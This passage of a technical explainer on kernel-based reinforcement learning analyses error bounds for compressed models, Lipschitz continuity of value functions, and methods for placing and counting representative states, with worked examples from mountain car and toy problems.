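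The bound tightens as the agent adds representatives only if the width stays fixed. In their experiments, Kveton and Theocharous set the width to roughly a sixth of the radius that their method guarantees, so it shrinks with the radius as representatives are added. At a radius of 0.1 this makes $\Delta$ equal to $e^{-1800}$, and at half that radius $e^{-7200}$. The bound therefore grows very rapidly as the agent adds representatives, even though the measured policies improved.

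Proposition 2 therefore justifies treating a smaller distance as better for a given kernel, but it can't be used to convert a distance of 0.1 into an error in units of reward. Any threshold for "too far" has to come from data.

### Distance to several representatives

KBSF needs a different argument because it spreads each sampled state over all representatives. A state may have one representative very close by and still take much of its value from distant ones. Barreto and colleagues therefore split the representatives around each sampled state into the $w$ nearest and the rest, using $w$ only in the analysis and not in the algorithm.

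In the notation used for KBSF's matrices, the total error in the row of KBRL's transition matrix for action $a$ and end state $s'_i$ is at most

$$\sum_z D_{iz} \sum_j \big|\,w_j(s'_i,a) - K^a_{zj}\,\big| .$$

The inner sum measures how differently the sampled state and representative $z$ weight the recorded transitions. It is small when the representative is close to $s'_i$, because the kernel is continuous. It can be as large as 2 when the representative is distant, but the representative's weight $D_{iz}$ goes to zero as the kernel $\bar g$, which assigns states to representatives, becomes narrower. Proposition 6 combines these two facts. For any desired accuracy, there is a distance $\delta$ such that a narrow enough $\bar g$ achieves that accuracy if every sampled state has its $w$-th nearest representative within $\delta$. In 2012, Barreto and colleagues proved the version for the single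 nearest representative.

Proposition 8 adds a rate:

$$|\hat V(s'_i) - \tilde V(s'_i)| \;\le\; \frac{2\,w\,C\,r_{\max}}{\tau\, k_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_j d_w(s'_j) \;+\; \varepsilon ,$$

where $d_w$ is the distance to the $w$-th nearest representative, $\tau$ is the width of KBRL's own kernel $g$, and $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of that kernel at width 1. The constant $k_{\min}$ is the smallest value $g$ can take and plays the same role as $\Delta$. The term $\varepsilon$, now an allowance chosen in advance, covers the weight on representatives beyond the $w$ nearest and the effect of spreading a state over several representatives. (The published proof takes the spread of the rewards to be at most $r_{\max}/2$, when it can be as large as $2r_{\max}$, but this slip affects only $\varepsilon$.)

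The example car from the valley floor, whose two nearest representatives are 0.10 and 0.27 away, shows the trade-off in choosing $w$, the number of nearest representatives counted. If $\bar g$ is a Gaussian of width 0.3 and $w = 1$, 56% of the weight lies outside the nearest representative, and $\varepsilon$ has to cover it. With $w = 2$, 26% lies outside, but $w$ times the distance to the farthest representative counted rises from 0.10 to 0.54. Setting $w = 1$ gives the smallest distance term but needs the narrowest kernel to keep $\varepsilon$ small.

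Narrowing $\bar g$ helps only if the representatives are close enough. Otherwise it ties each state to a single distant representative, which Barreto and colleagues warn can make the approximation worse. Widening $g$ always reduces the distance term, but a very wide kernel averages over the whole log, so the two models match because both have become useless.

The toy problem with representatives at 0.2 and 0.8 shows how loose Proposition 8 is. The largest difference between KBSF and KBRL at the recorded end states was 0.75, while Proposition 8 with $w = 1$ gives a limit of about 4.4 million. Another bound from Barreto and colleagues, which uses the actual matrices, gives 36. This is still more than three times the largest possible value, but most of the looseness clearly comes from replacing the actual weights with the worst-case constant $k_{\min}$.

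### Both bounds measure against KBRL

Both theorems compare the small model with KBRL on the same log. The error that matters to an agent has another part:

$$|V^*(s) - \tilde V(s)| \;\le\; \underbrace{|V^*(s) - \hat V(s)|}_{\text{KBRL's own error}} + \underbrace{|\hat V(s) - \tilde V(s)|}_{\text{compression error}} .$$

Suppose the reward on the right-hand side of the toy problem is a coin toss between 0 and 1, and the log happens to contain two 1s, which has a probability of one quarter. State 0.9 is then worth 5, but KBRL estimates its value as 9.97. If all four recorded states are representatives, the cover radius and the bound in Proposition 2 are both zero, yet the prediction is still wrong by about 5. Neither theorem accounts for estimation error. Barreto and colleagues suggest analysing KBSF without KBRL as the reference, since KBRL is only an approximation.

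$L_V$ in Proposition 2 is also the slope of KBRL's values, because the proof only moves the end states at which those values are evaluated. KBRL's values always have a finite slope because they are averages with smooth kernel weights. With the numbers above, the slope is at most about 90, even if the true values jump. A finite bound is therefore not evidence that the true value function changes gradually.

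Reducing the two parts of the error also calls for opposite changes in the kernel width. Ormoneit and Sen's proof that KBRL approaches the best policy requires the width to shrink towards zero as the log grows. But $\Delta$ and $k_{\min}$ drop sharply as the width shrinks, so the cover radius would have to shrink exponentially faster than the width to keep the compression bounds small.

### When the true value function has a finite slope

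The simpler bound given at the start, a representative's own error plus $L$ times the distance, does limit the difference between predicted and true values. It requires the true value function to have a finite Lipschitz constant, which depends on the combination of rewards, state transitions and discount factor.

Take two states at distance $d$ and apply the same actions to both. Suppose rewards differ by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance, and one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L_P$. After $t$ steps the states are at most $L_P^t d$ apart, and their discounted rewards differ by at most $L_r(\gamma L_P)^t d$. Adding up all steps gives

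$$L_V \le \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_P} \qquad \text{if } \gamma L_P < 1 .$$

So states may move apart, as long as discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the gap between the states grows. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) proves this for the optimal value function by showing that each sweep of value iteration turns a slope of $L$ into at most $L_r + \gamma L_P L$. It also notes that much of the literature assumes $L_P \le 1$, which always satisfies the condition.

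A fixed policy adds another source of divergence, because nearby states may lead to different actions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore requires

$$\gamma\,(L_P^s + L_\pi L_P^a) < 1,$$

where $L_P^s$ and $L_P^a$ measure how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the action, and $L_\pi$ measures how quickly the policy's action changes with the state. A policy that switches abruptly from pushing left to pushing right has no finite $L_\pi$, so it fails the condition however smooth the physics is.

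The mountain car fails even the simpler condition. Near the top of the right-hand hill, one step can increase the rescaled distance between two cars by 9%, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the product $\gamma L_P$ is 1.08, which is above 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would be 0.98, and the condition would hold, at least on the hill. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that the value function's slope is infinite.

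In *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, Harder and Peitz (2024) bounded the difference in value between states when $\gamma L_P$ is greater than 1. For a fixed policy and a bounded state space, the values of two states a distance $d$ apart differ by at most a constant times $d^\beta$, with $\beta = \ln(1/\gamma)/\ln L_P$. They also constructed a continuous-time system that reaches this bound exactly, so the discount factor and these slopes alone cannot give a better bound.

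If a car always pushes right, its engine exactly balances gravity at position 0.386, so a car at rest there never moves and has a value of −100. A car slightly farther right slowly moves away, and its distance from the balance point grows by about 8.6% per step until the car reaches the flag.

| Start to the right of the balance point | Steps to the flag | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | −100 |
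| 0.0000001 | about 176 | −83 |
| 0.00001 | about 120 | −70 |
| 0.001 | about 65 | −48 |

Here $\beta$ is about 0.12, so halving the difference in value requires starting about 300 times closer. A representative at the balance point would give the agent a misleading value for practically every neighbour, however close. The optimal policy avoids this problem because a car that close to the balance point does better to roll back and take another run-up.

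Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, proved the corresponding result for the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the long-run rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. If $\lambda$ is below $-\ln\gamma$, the value function has a finite slope at that state. If $\lambda$ is above it, the best general guarantee is a power of the distance, with exponent $-\ln\gamma/\lambda$. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes $\lambda$ as typically positive in many continuous-control environments. A positive $\lambda$ can still be below the threshold, but the threshold is only 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so it does not take much instability to exceed it.

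Harder and Peitz prove that Gaussian noise at every step makes a value function differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable. Their example without noise is the logistic map, which sends a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to $4x(1-x)$. With $x$ itself as the reward and a discount factor of at least 0.5, its value function has no well-defined slope anywhere. Even with noise, their formula still allows steep slopes. For values that span a range of 5, a discount factor of 0.8 and noise of 0.01, it allows slopes of about 160, enough to cross the whole range within a distance of 0.03.

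*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines a state's value as the probability of reaching a target from it, and assumes that the probability distribution over next states changes gradually with the current state. If nearby states also offer matching actions, this limits how fast values can change with distance, without any condition on the discount factor. The assumption rules out deterministic movement, because the distributions for two different next states don't overlap, however close those states are.

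### Collisions, contacts and goal boundaries

Some value functions are discontinuous, and for these no power of the distance bounds the error. The simplest cause is a discontinuous reward. *Efficient Sampling in POMDPs with Lipschitz Bandits for Motion Planning* (2021) studies a vehicle that receives a fixed penalty if it collides and none if it narrowly misses. This makes the action values discontinuous, although the paper argues that noise in movement and observation smooths the jumps.

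Physical contact can make the value function jump even when the costs are smooth. Banjanin and Burden (2017), in *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems*, simulated a two-legged robot whose legs push with different forces depending on which feet touch the ground. When the robot landed, its optimal value function had kinks as a function of the body's initial tilt, but a function with kinks can still have a finite Lipschitz constant. When the robot took off, the value function jumped, because a tiny change in tilt changed which foot left the ground first and therefore the forces that followed.

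The trouble occurs where several contacts begin or end at the same moment. Banjanin and Burden argue that such states should not be ignored for complex movements, even though they usually make up a negligible share of the state space. If $n$ contacts change almost simultaneously in each of $k$ cycles, the smooth region can break up into as many as $(n!)^k$ pieces. Four feet and three cycles allow up to 13,824 pieces, and a regular gait stays close to many of the borders between them.

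The value jumps at a goal or other boundary when a trajectory only grazes it. For example, one car barely reaches the goal, while another that starts from almost the same state stops just short. Munos and Moore, in *Barycentric Interpolators for Continuous Space and Time Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out by requiring that wherever a trajectory can run along the boundary, the agent also has one action that takes it strictly inside and another that takes it strictly outside.

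A continuous-time mountain car violates this condition at the flag. The engine changes only the acceleration, so it cannot make a car with zero speed there immediately move into or out of the goal region. The violation does no harm here, because the engine can push a car uphill from anywhere beyond 0.386. But if the flag were at 0.3, a car that stopped just short of it would roll back and need another run-up, so the optimal value would jump there.

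The discount factor can matter here too. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) deals with tasks in which an agent must reach a target while avoiding failure. A large discount factor can make its value function discontinuous, while a factor of 0.95 kept the function Lipschitz in the drone-racing and highway experiments. But if the factor is too small, starting states from which the agent takes a long time to reach the target get values near zero.

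Adding representatives near a jump in value reduces the number of states whose nearest representative lies on the other side of the jump, so the average error can fall as the cover radius shrinks. It does not reduce the worst error, because two states on opposite sides differ by the full jump however close they are.

### The worst-case radius and the current distance

The cover radius is one number for the whole model, whereas an acting agent can measure the distance from its current state to that state's representative. This distance does not appear in Proposition 2 or Proposition 8, because both replace the recorded states with their representatives but leave the current state unchanged.

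Barreto and colleagues show in their Proposition 3 that if KBSF weights the recorded transitions as KBRL does, the two methods' predictions for any state and action differ by at most $\gamma$ times the limit for the recorded end states. The guarantee therefore covers even the car in the far-left corner, where KBRL's prediction is also a guess.

The guarantee also requires the agent to keep every transition. The online version of KBSF discards them and averages the representatives' values directly, so Proposition 3 no longer applies. Proposition 10 replaces it and covers the state the agent has just encountered, which is by then part of the data. That state's distance from the representatives now affects the bound, because a distant new state enlarges the cover radius. Proposition 6 is also the basis for the distance test that the online version uses to add representatives.

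The simpler bound is more informative for judging a single state. With the illustrative slope of 40, the distance term is 4 for the example car at distance 0.10. Using the cover radius of 0.25 instead would give 10 for every logged state, which is too high for most of them. The distance term for the car in the corner is 12, so the worst case over the log is too low for that car.

The distances along the agent's likely route matter as well as the distance at its current state. For a fixed policy, the compression error at a state is at most the one-step error there plus $\gamma$ times the average error at the next states. A car can start right next to a representative and then drive into a poorly covered region, and the errors in that region affect the predicted value at its starting state.

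## Choosing where representatives go and how many to keep

A smaller cover radius tightens the bounds on compression error, so an agent with room for $k$ representatives would ideally place them to make that radius as small as possible. Finding the best placement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every log. Agents instead use faster methods, four of which are common. Only two of the four guarantee anything about the radius.

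### Four placement methods

*Random sampling* picks $k$ of the logged states, each with the same probability. It takes almost no computation, but most picks land where the agent has spent most of its time. If a region holds 1% of the logged states, 100 picks have about a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 picks to reduce that chance to 5%.

*K-means* looks for the $k$ centres with the smallest average squared distance to the samples:

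1. Choose $k$ starting centres, for example $k$ random samples.
2. Assign every sample to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

No round of k-means increases the average squared distance, so the procedure always ends, though not always at the best arrangement. In a log of 100,000 samples, a single unusual state's squared distance has a weight of only 1/100,000 in the average. K-means may therefore leave that state far from every centre, and it doesn't guarantee a bound on the cover radius. The centres are also averages, so a centre may not be a state the agent has visited.

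*Greedy k-centre* works on the largest distance directly. Barreto and colleagues tested a version that Gonzalez published in 1985:

1. Make any sample the first representative.
2. Find the sample that is farthest from its nearest representative, and add it as a new representative.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are $k$ representatives.

The resulting cover radius is at most twice the smallest possible one. To see why, suppose the algorithm stops with a cover radius of $r$, and let $x$ be a sample at distance $r$ from its nearest representative. Every representative after the first was at least $r$ away from all earlier ones, so the $k$ representatives and $x$ are $k+1$ points at least $r$ apart. For any other set of $k$ representatives, two of these points must share a nearest representative. If both are within $R$ of it, they are at most $2R$ apart, so $R$ is at least $r/2$. For arbitrary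 distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor than two unless P = NP.

*Cover trees* arrange the samples in layers of increasing detail, and Kveton and Theocharous use them to choose their representatives. With all distances rescaled to be at most 1, the samples at depth $j$ are at least $1/2^j$ apart, and each sample at depth $j+1$ has a parent at depth $j$ within a distance of $1/2^j$. The steps from a sample at depth $j$ down to any of its descendants add up to at most

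$$\frac{1}{2^j} + \frac{1}{2^{j+1}} + \frac{1}{2^{j+2}} + \dots = \frac{1}{2^{j-1}},$$

so this is the largest cover radius that the layer can have. To get $k$ representatives, the agent takes the deepest layer with at most $k$ samples. The next layer has more than $k$ samples, all at least $1/2^{j+1}$ apart. By the same argument as for greedy k-centre, no set of $k$ representatives can then have a radius below $1/2^{j+2}$. The layer's radius is at most eight times that.

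One cover tree gives this guarantee for every $k$. The greedy method also gives a guarantee for every $k$, since its first $k$ picks are within a factor of two of optimal. But a new sample can change the greedy order from the second pick onwards, while inserting a sample into a cover tree takes time of order $\log n$. An agent can therefore keep the tree up to date as it learns, though the tree's guarantee is looser than the greedy method's.

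A layer often has far fewer than $k$ samples, sometimes only a tenth of $k$. Kveton and Theocharous fill the remaining places with samples from the next layer, in the order they entered the tree. Extra representatives can't increase the radius, so the guarantee still holds.

### One rare state among a hundred common ones

Suppose the state is a single number and the log contains 50 samples at 0, 50 at 1 and one at 4. The agent can keep two representatives.

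| Placement | Representatives | Distance from state 4 | Cover radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0 and 1.06 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Greedy k-centre, started at 0 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cover tree with its root at 0 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest possible radius | 0.5 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

K-means groups the rare state, 4, with the 50 samples at 1 because this gives a total squared distance of 8.8. Giving state 4 its own centre would put 0 and 1 together at 0.5, for a total of 25. If k-means starts with centres at 0 and 4, it stays at this worse total, although the cover radius is smaller. Random sampling includes state 4 only 2% of the time and otherwise leaves it at least 3 away from both representatives. Greedy k-centre gives a radius of 1, which is twice the optimum and its worst-case factor, but only because the best placement uses 0.5, which is not in the log. No pair of logged states gives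 a radius below 1.

This difference matters most when the rare states are dangerous, as they often are. An attempt that reaches a cliff edge tends to end soon afterwards, and a cautious operator keeps away from the edge, so the log contains few samples from there. Suppose the transition from state 4 gives a reward of −100 and all others give 0. In a counting model with the k-means centres, that transition is one of 51 in its neighbourhood, so the model's reward there is −1.96. The model therefore predicts almost no harm at state 4 and a little at state 1, where there is none. With representatives at 0 and 4, the model correctly assigns the reward of −100 to state 4.

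The k-means centres, however, give the better warning. With them, state 4 has a distance of 2.94 and state 1 has a distance of 0.06, so any reasonable threshold raises an alarm at state 4. Greedy k-centre gives state 4 a distance of zero, so it raises no alarm even though the prediction there is based on a single sample. An agent that uses distance to detect sparse data may therefore do worse with the placement that has the smaller cover radius, unless it also tracks how much data supports each representative.

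Greedy k-centre also treats faulty readings the same way as rare states. If the 4 came from a broken sensor, one of the agent's two representatives is an error, and states 0 and 1 share the other. Every further fault that lies far from everything else also gets a representative before the ordinary states get a second one. K-means is somewhat less sensitive to faults. In this example, it gives a single outlier its own centre only if the outlier lies beyond about 6, but three samples at 4 are enough to get a centre there.

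One remedy is to ignore the few most distant samples, or to require a minimum number of samples near each representative. These filters remove sensor faults, but they also remove real states that the agent has seen only once, such as a cliff edge. Distinguishing the two requires information other than distance, such as whether the reading is physically possible given the previous state.

### Placement methods in experiments

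Kveton and Theocharous compared cover trees, k-means and random sampling on the mountain car and Acrobot tasks. They used up to 1,024 representatives and varied only their placement. Cover trees usually produced the best policies and the smallest cover radius, and their advantage was largest when there were few representatives. Kveton and Theocharous explain that k-means and random sampling concentrate representatives in densely sampled regions, while cover trees spread them evenly over all regions with data.

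These tasks have only two and four state variables. In the 64-variable image-browsing task, Kveton and Theocharous chose representatives only with cover trees and compared the resulting policy with other kinds of policy. The reward rose as they added representatives, but it's unclear from this experiment whether k-means would have done as well.

Barreto and colleagues used k-means in most of their experiments, although their theory depends on the largest distance, not the average. They therefore repeated the puddle-world experiment with four ways of placing the representative states. An even grid over the whole square did best and random sampling did worst. Greedy k-centre did slightly better than k-means, but they describe the difference as not very significant.

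The evidence for minimising the cover radius is positive but limited. It comes from three small simulated tasks, and in one of them the gain over k-means was marginal. Like the other experiments with these models, the comparisons measure only how well the final policy performs, not whether distance indicates large errors. The even grid's success suggests that coverage matters, but such a grid is impractical with many state variables.

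A short distance is also only a proxy for how well the representatives work in KBSF, which approximates the transition probabilities at each sampled state by a weighted average of those at the representatives. Barreto and colleagues point out that ideal representatives would allow this average to be exact for every sampled state. Such a set may not exist when there are fewer representatives than samples, and it is hard to find even if it does. Placing representatives close to the samples is a reasonable substitute if nearby states behave alike. Where they do not, Barreto and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the task to put more representatives in the most important regions.

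K-means did far worse in a different setting. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) wrapped a trained policy in a network that makes its choices easier to explain. The network stores example states for each action, as vectors from inside the policy's neural network, and scores each action by how similar the current state is to that action's examples. On Bipedal Walker, a simulated walking robot, the wrapped policy earned an average reward of −106 with k-means centres as the examples. With examples from Vamshi and Yang's own method, it earned 312, the same as the original policy.

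That method first learns a space in which states with the same action lie close together, then picks the real state nearest to each action's learned centre. Vamshi and Yang argue that simple averages ignore the shape of the data and can be central without being informative. Their examples are used to select actions rather than predict values, so the result is little evidence about the cover radius, but it shows that a placement method that works well on raw positions and speeds can fail on a neural network's internal vectors.

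### Adding representatives during learning

All of this assumes that the log already exists. An agent that is still learning will reach states that no earlier representative covers. This probably happened in the helicopter experiment, where the representatives stayed fixed.

The incremental version of KBSF can add representatives as it runs. Barreto and colleagues use a kernel-value threshold of 0.01. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, $\exp(-d^2/2)$, this means a newly visited state becomes a representative if it is more than 3.03 away from every existing one.

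The new representative starts without any data. For each representative $z$ and action, the agent stores $W_z$, the total kernel weight of all the transitions it has processed so far. When a new batch arrives, it updates the transition probabilities by

$$\bar p_{zz'} \;\leftarrow\; \frac{W_z\,\bar p_{zz'} + b_{zz'}}{W_z + w_z},$$

where $w_z$ is the total weight of the new transitions and $b_{zz'}$ is the part of that weight that leads to $z'$. Rewards follow the same pattern. The agent can then discard the batch. If an established representative has $W_z = 99$ and a probability of 0.5 of moving to $z'$, a new transition of weight 1 that leads to $z'$ raises this only to 0.505. For a new representative with $W_z = 0$, the same transition sets the probability to 1.

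As soon as the agent stores a state, the distance there drops from more than 3 to zero, although the agent may have learned almost nothing about it. The agent cannot use transitions from earlier batches, because it has already discarded them. A warning based on distance alone therefore stops after one visit. $W_z$ doesn't have this problem, and the algorithm has to store it anyway.

Unlike greedy k-centre, which follows the usual practice of fixing the number of representatives, a distance threshold fixes the radius and lets the number vary. The number can't grow forever if the states stay within a bounded region, because only so many representatives fit when all the added ones are farther apart than the threshold. Incremental KBSF never deletes representatives, but PI-SRL, a method that calls in a backup controller in unfamiliar states, has a rule for deleting stored states.

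Barreto and colleagues tested the growing model on *triple pole balancing*, a task with eight state variables in which a cart has to keep three hinged poles upright. The agent started with 200 representatives and a million random transitions, as in the two-pole task. It then collected more data with its own policy, choosing a random action 30% of the time, and updated the model after every million transitions until it had processed 10 million. The tests used 256 starting states that covered all combinations of directions in which the poles can lean.

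| Method | Transitions | Success rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBSF, single batch | 1 million | Below 55% | Not the limiting factor |
| Fitted Q-iteration, single batch | 1 million | Below 55% | 78 minutes with medium-sized trees |
| Incremental KBSF | 10 million | About 80% | Under 20 minutes |

The number of representatives grew quickly from 200 into the thousands and then began to level off. Barreto and colleagues attribute the fast early growth to the agent reaching regions it had not visited before. Growth must eventually slow in a bounded region, so the levelling off shows that the agent had stopped finding states beyond the threshold, but not that the threshold was small enough.

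In a separate test, fitted Q-iteration was also run on ten batches of a million transitions. With medium-sized trees it improved considerably but still performed worse than incremental KBSF, and with coarser trees its performance declined. Training a single agent with the most detailed trees would have taken over four days. Incremental KBSF used less than 0.03 GB of memory, while batch KBSF would have needed about 2 GB for the same performance.

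It's unclear how much of the improvement from below 55% to about 80% came from adding representatives, because the amount of data also grew tenfold and most of the new data came from a policy better than random. A run with 10 million transitions and a fixed set of 200 representatives would have separated these effects, but Barreto and colleagues do not report such a run.

### How many representatives are enough

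Barreto and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using as many representatives as computing power allows. Kveton and Theocharous instead suggest trying models of increasing size, for example by doubling $k$, until the policy is good enough.

Repeatedly doubling $k$, the number of representatives, adds little computation. Each round of policy iteration takes on the order of $k^3$ operations, so a model with half as many representatives takes about an eighth as many operations per round. If all the models need about the same number of rounds, solving the smaller ones adds only about a seventh to the computation for the last one. With a cover tree, choosing the representatives for each further $k$ takes almost no extra computation, while k-means has to start again every time.

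It is hard to know when to stop adding representatives. If states fill their space evenly, doubling $k$ reduces the cover radius by about 29% at best with two variables, but only by about 8% with eight. A policy can therefore seem to have stopped improving when the radius has hardly changed. It can also stop improving because the remaining error is estimation error, as was probably the case in the HIV task.

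The trade-off between compression error and estimation error, which roughly correspond to what statisticians call bias and variance, means that more representatives can even make predictions worse. Take a value that rises by 10 as a single state variable goes from 0 to 1. The agent has 1,500 evenly spread samples of it, each with random noise of standard deviation 5, and averages them within $k$ equal neighbourhoods. The mean squared error is then about

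$$\underbrace{\frac{10^2}{12k^2}}_{\text{compression}} + \underbrace{\frac{5^2\,k}{1500}}_{\text{estimation}} .$$

| Neighbourhoods | Compression | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Ten neighbourhoods are best in this case. With 100, every state is at most 0.005 from its representative, but the total error is almost seven times as large because each average uses only 15 samples. Ten times as much data would raise the best number of neighbourhoods to about 22.

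Barreto and colleagues make the same argument for KBSF. They expect bias to fall and variance to rise as the number of representatives approaches the number of samples, if the placement method is reasonable. They offer this as an intuition, without proof. The effect should be weaker than in the table, since a KBSF representative averages over all the transitions within reach of its kernel, however many other representatives are nearby.

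Vamshi and Yang varied the number of stored examples in two environments. As the number increased, the reward on Bipedal Walker rose and then levelled off, while the reward on the Atari game Pong rose and then declined. They attribute the difference to the inputs. Bipedal Walker provides physical quantities such as positions and speeds, while Pong provides raw pixels that a neural network has to encode, and they argue that noise from this encoding builds up as examples are added. This is plausible, but they did not test it, as they could have done by adding noise to Bipedal Walker's inputs. The two tasks also differ in other ways, including whether the actions are continuous. The safest conclusion is that the best number depends on the task and that storing more examples can lower the reward.

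The number of state variables matters even more. The *covering number* of a space is the smallest number of representatives that puts every point within a given radius of one of them. Under the maximum norm, which takes the largest difference in any one variable as the distance, a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these fit along each side of the unit cube, so covering it takes $5^m$ representatives for $m$ variables, or 25 for two variables and 390,625 for eight. Straight-line distance requires more representatives because a ball of radius 0.1 does not reach the corners of such a cube. Comparing the volumes of the ball and the unit cube gives a minimum of 32 representatives for two variables and more than 24 million for eight.

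The triple-pole agent managed with a few thousand representatives for eight variables. Even under the maximum norm, 6,561 evenly spaced representatives would only reduce the cover radius to 0.17, so the agent can't have covered the whole space finely. It didn't need to, because most combinations of positions and speeds rarely occur. Similarly, the 64-variable image task contains only 10,000 images, so 10,000 representatives would give a cover radius of zero. An agent needs only enough representatives to cover the states it encounters. If those states lie close to a low-dimensional surface, the number needed grows with the dimension of that surface. A distance-based warning is most useful in the rest of the space, which remains uncovered.

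### Refining by visits or by disagreement

An agent can also start with a few large neighbourhoods and split them only where more detail helps. In *Adaptive-Resolution Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Exploration in Deterministic Domains*, Bernstein and Shimkin (2009) split a region once the agent has visited it a set number of times, and stop when the region reaches a minimum size. This is meant to add detail near the best route, where the agent needs it and spends more time as it improves. The regions can overlap, and each action has its own set, so the agent can distinguish states finely for one action and coarsely for another.

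For problems without randomness, they prove a limit on how many steps the agent can take while its policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. One version of this limit is proportional to the number of regions the agent ends up with, which may be far below the number in a uniformly fine grid. A low visit threshold leads the agent to create regions it doesn't need, while a high one means it takes longer to find a good route.

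In the worst case, the limit on the number of representatives still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, $m$. If a step never moves two states farther apart, the limit grows roughly as $(1/\varepsilon)^m$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in a two-variable problem multiplies the limit by four. The exponent is larger if steps can increase distances by more than discounting offsets. If distances grow by 9% per step, as they do near the top of the mountain car's hill, and $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the tolerance multiplies the limit by about 145,000.

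Frequent visits do not always mean that a region needs more detail. Finton (2018), in *When Do Differences Matter?*, splits neighbourhoods only when their states call for different decisions or have clearly different values. His agent starts with nearest-representative neighbourhoods, like those of Kveton and Theocharous, and refines them in four steps:

1. During an attempt, the agent notes "surprising" states, where the result of an action does not fit the stored values.
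2. After the attempt, it returns to each of these states in the simulator and tries every action until the state leaves its neighbourhood. It does the same from the neighbourhood's representative.
3. It compares the two sets of results. The states are compatible if the same actions are best or nearly best in both, and if their values differ by no more than a set tolerance.
4. If they are incompatible, the surprising state becomes a new representative. From time to time, the agent also merges neighbourhoods that turn out to be compatible.

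In the toy problem with representatives at 0.2 and 0.8, the states 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 are all equally far from their representatives. A value tolerance of 0.5 would separate 0.1 from 0.3, because their values differ by 0.9, but would keep 0.7 and 0.9 together.

Finton tested the method on a task where the controller must keep a puck on top of a hill by pushing it left or right at every step. The only reward is −1 for sliding down and hitting a wall. In most controllable states either push works. The choice matters only at the edges of the controllable region, where the wrong push makes a fall inevitable. A single diagonal line through the two-variable state space separates the states that require a left push from those that require a right push, so two well-chosen neighbourhoods are enough.

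Finton judged the neighbourhoods separately from the agent that created them by giving them to a new agent, which learned all the values from scratch. The scores are averages over ten training runs, and the tests stopped after 5 million steps.

| Neighbourhoods | Number | Steps before falling |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal line, designed by hand | 2 | 5,000,000 |
| Learned by splitting on disagreement | 24 | 5,000,000 |
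| Uniform grid | 100 | Fewer than the learned set |
| Finest along visited routes, with needless detail removed | 117 | Fewer than the uniform grid |
| Finest along visited routes, original version | More than 117 | At most 2,215 |

The last set's poor result is evidence against refining wherever the agent has been. Much of its detail lay along the route of one early failure, so information about a fall had to pass through a long chain of tiny neighbourhoods before it reached the states where the agent could still have prevented it. But Finton built this set from two routes to approximate an earlier method, and a full implementation might have done better. His approach also differs from Bernstein and Shimkin's method, which keeps choosing new routes as it learns.

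Even the learned set had more neighbourhoods than necessary. The agent kept adding representatives far down the slopes, where values were lower but no action could prevent a fall. When Finton started it with two well-placed representatives, it added only two more.

Splitting by disagreement requires the agent to be able to return to a chosen state and try every action, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real robot. The method also assumes a limited set of actions and little randomness, and it measures disagreement using values that the agent is still learning. Finton therefore has the agent update the relevant values several times before it splits anything.

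It also weakens the link between distance and error. A neighbourhood in which pushing left is always the correct action can stretch across most of the state space, and a state at its far end may be as predictable as one next to the representative. A large distance there is a warning sign if all the agent's data come from one end of the neighbourhood, but not if the data cover the whole neighbourhood. To also detect unfamiliar states by distance, an agent that places representatives this way needs a second set spread evenly over its data.

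## Choosing the distance

So far, distance has mostly meant straight-line distance between rescaled states. The rescaling alone can determine which representative state is nearest, and therefore the predicted value and the warning.

A car is at position −0.3, rolling right at speed 0.063. Multiplying only the speed by 12.9 gives both variables the same range.

| Representative state | Distance with raw speed | Distance with speed × 12.9 | Value |
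|---|---|---|---|
| Valley floor, at rest | 0.19 | 0.83 | −63.4 |
| Left slope, at rest | 0.54 | 0.97 | not needed here |
| Right slope, climbing | 0.36 | 0.45 | −12.2 |

The agent copies the valley floor's value of −63.4 if the distance uses raw speeds, and the right slope's value of −12.2 if the speeds are rescaled. The true value of the car's state is −14.0, since the car reaches the flag in 15 steps if it keeps pushing right.

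### Rescaling and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest fix is to divide each variable by its range, but the range depends on the most extreme values in the log. In this example, the right slope is nearest only if the factor for speed is above about 5. A single faulty speed reading of 0.7 would lower the factor to 2.3 and make the valley floor nearest again. Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to one bad reading. Both methods give every variable a similar weight, whether or not it matters for the task.

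*Mahalanobis distance* also takes account of variables that move together. For a log with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of a state $s$ from the mean is

$$d_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

Suppose two variables have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) but 8.9 for (2, −2), because the two variables are usually high or low together and (2, −2) breaks that pattern.

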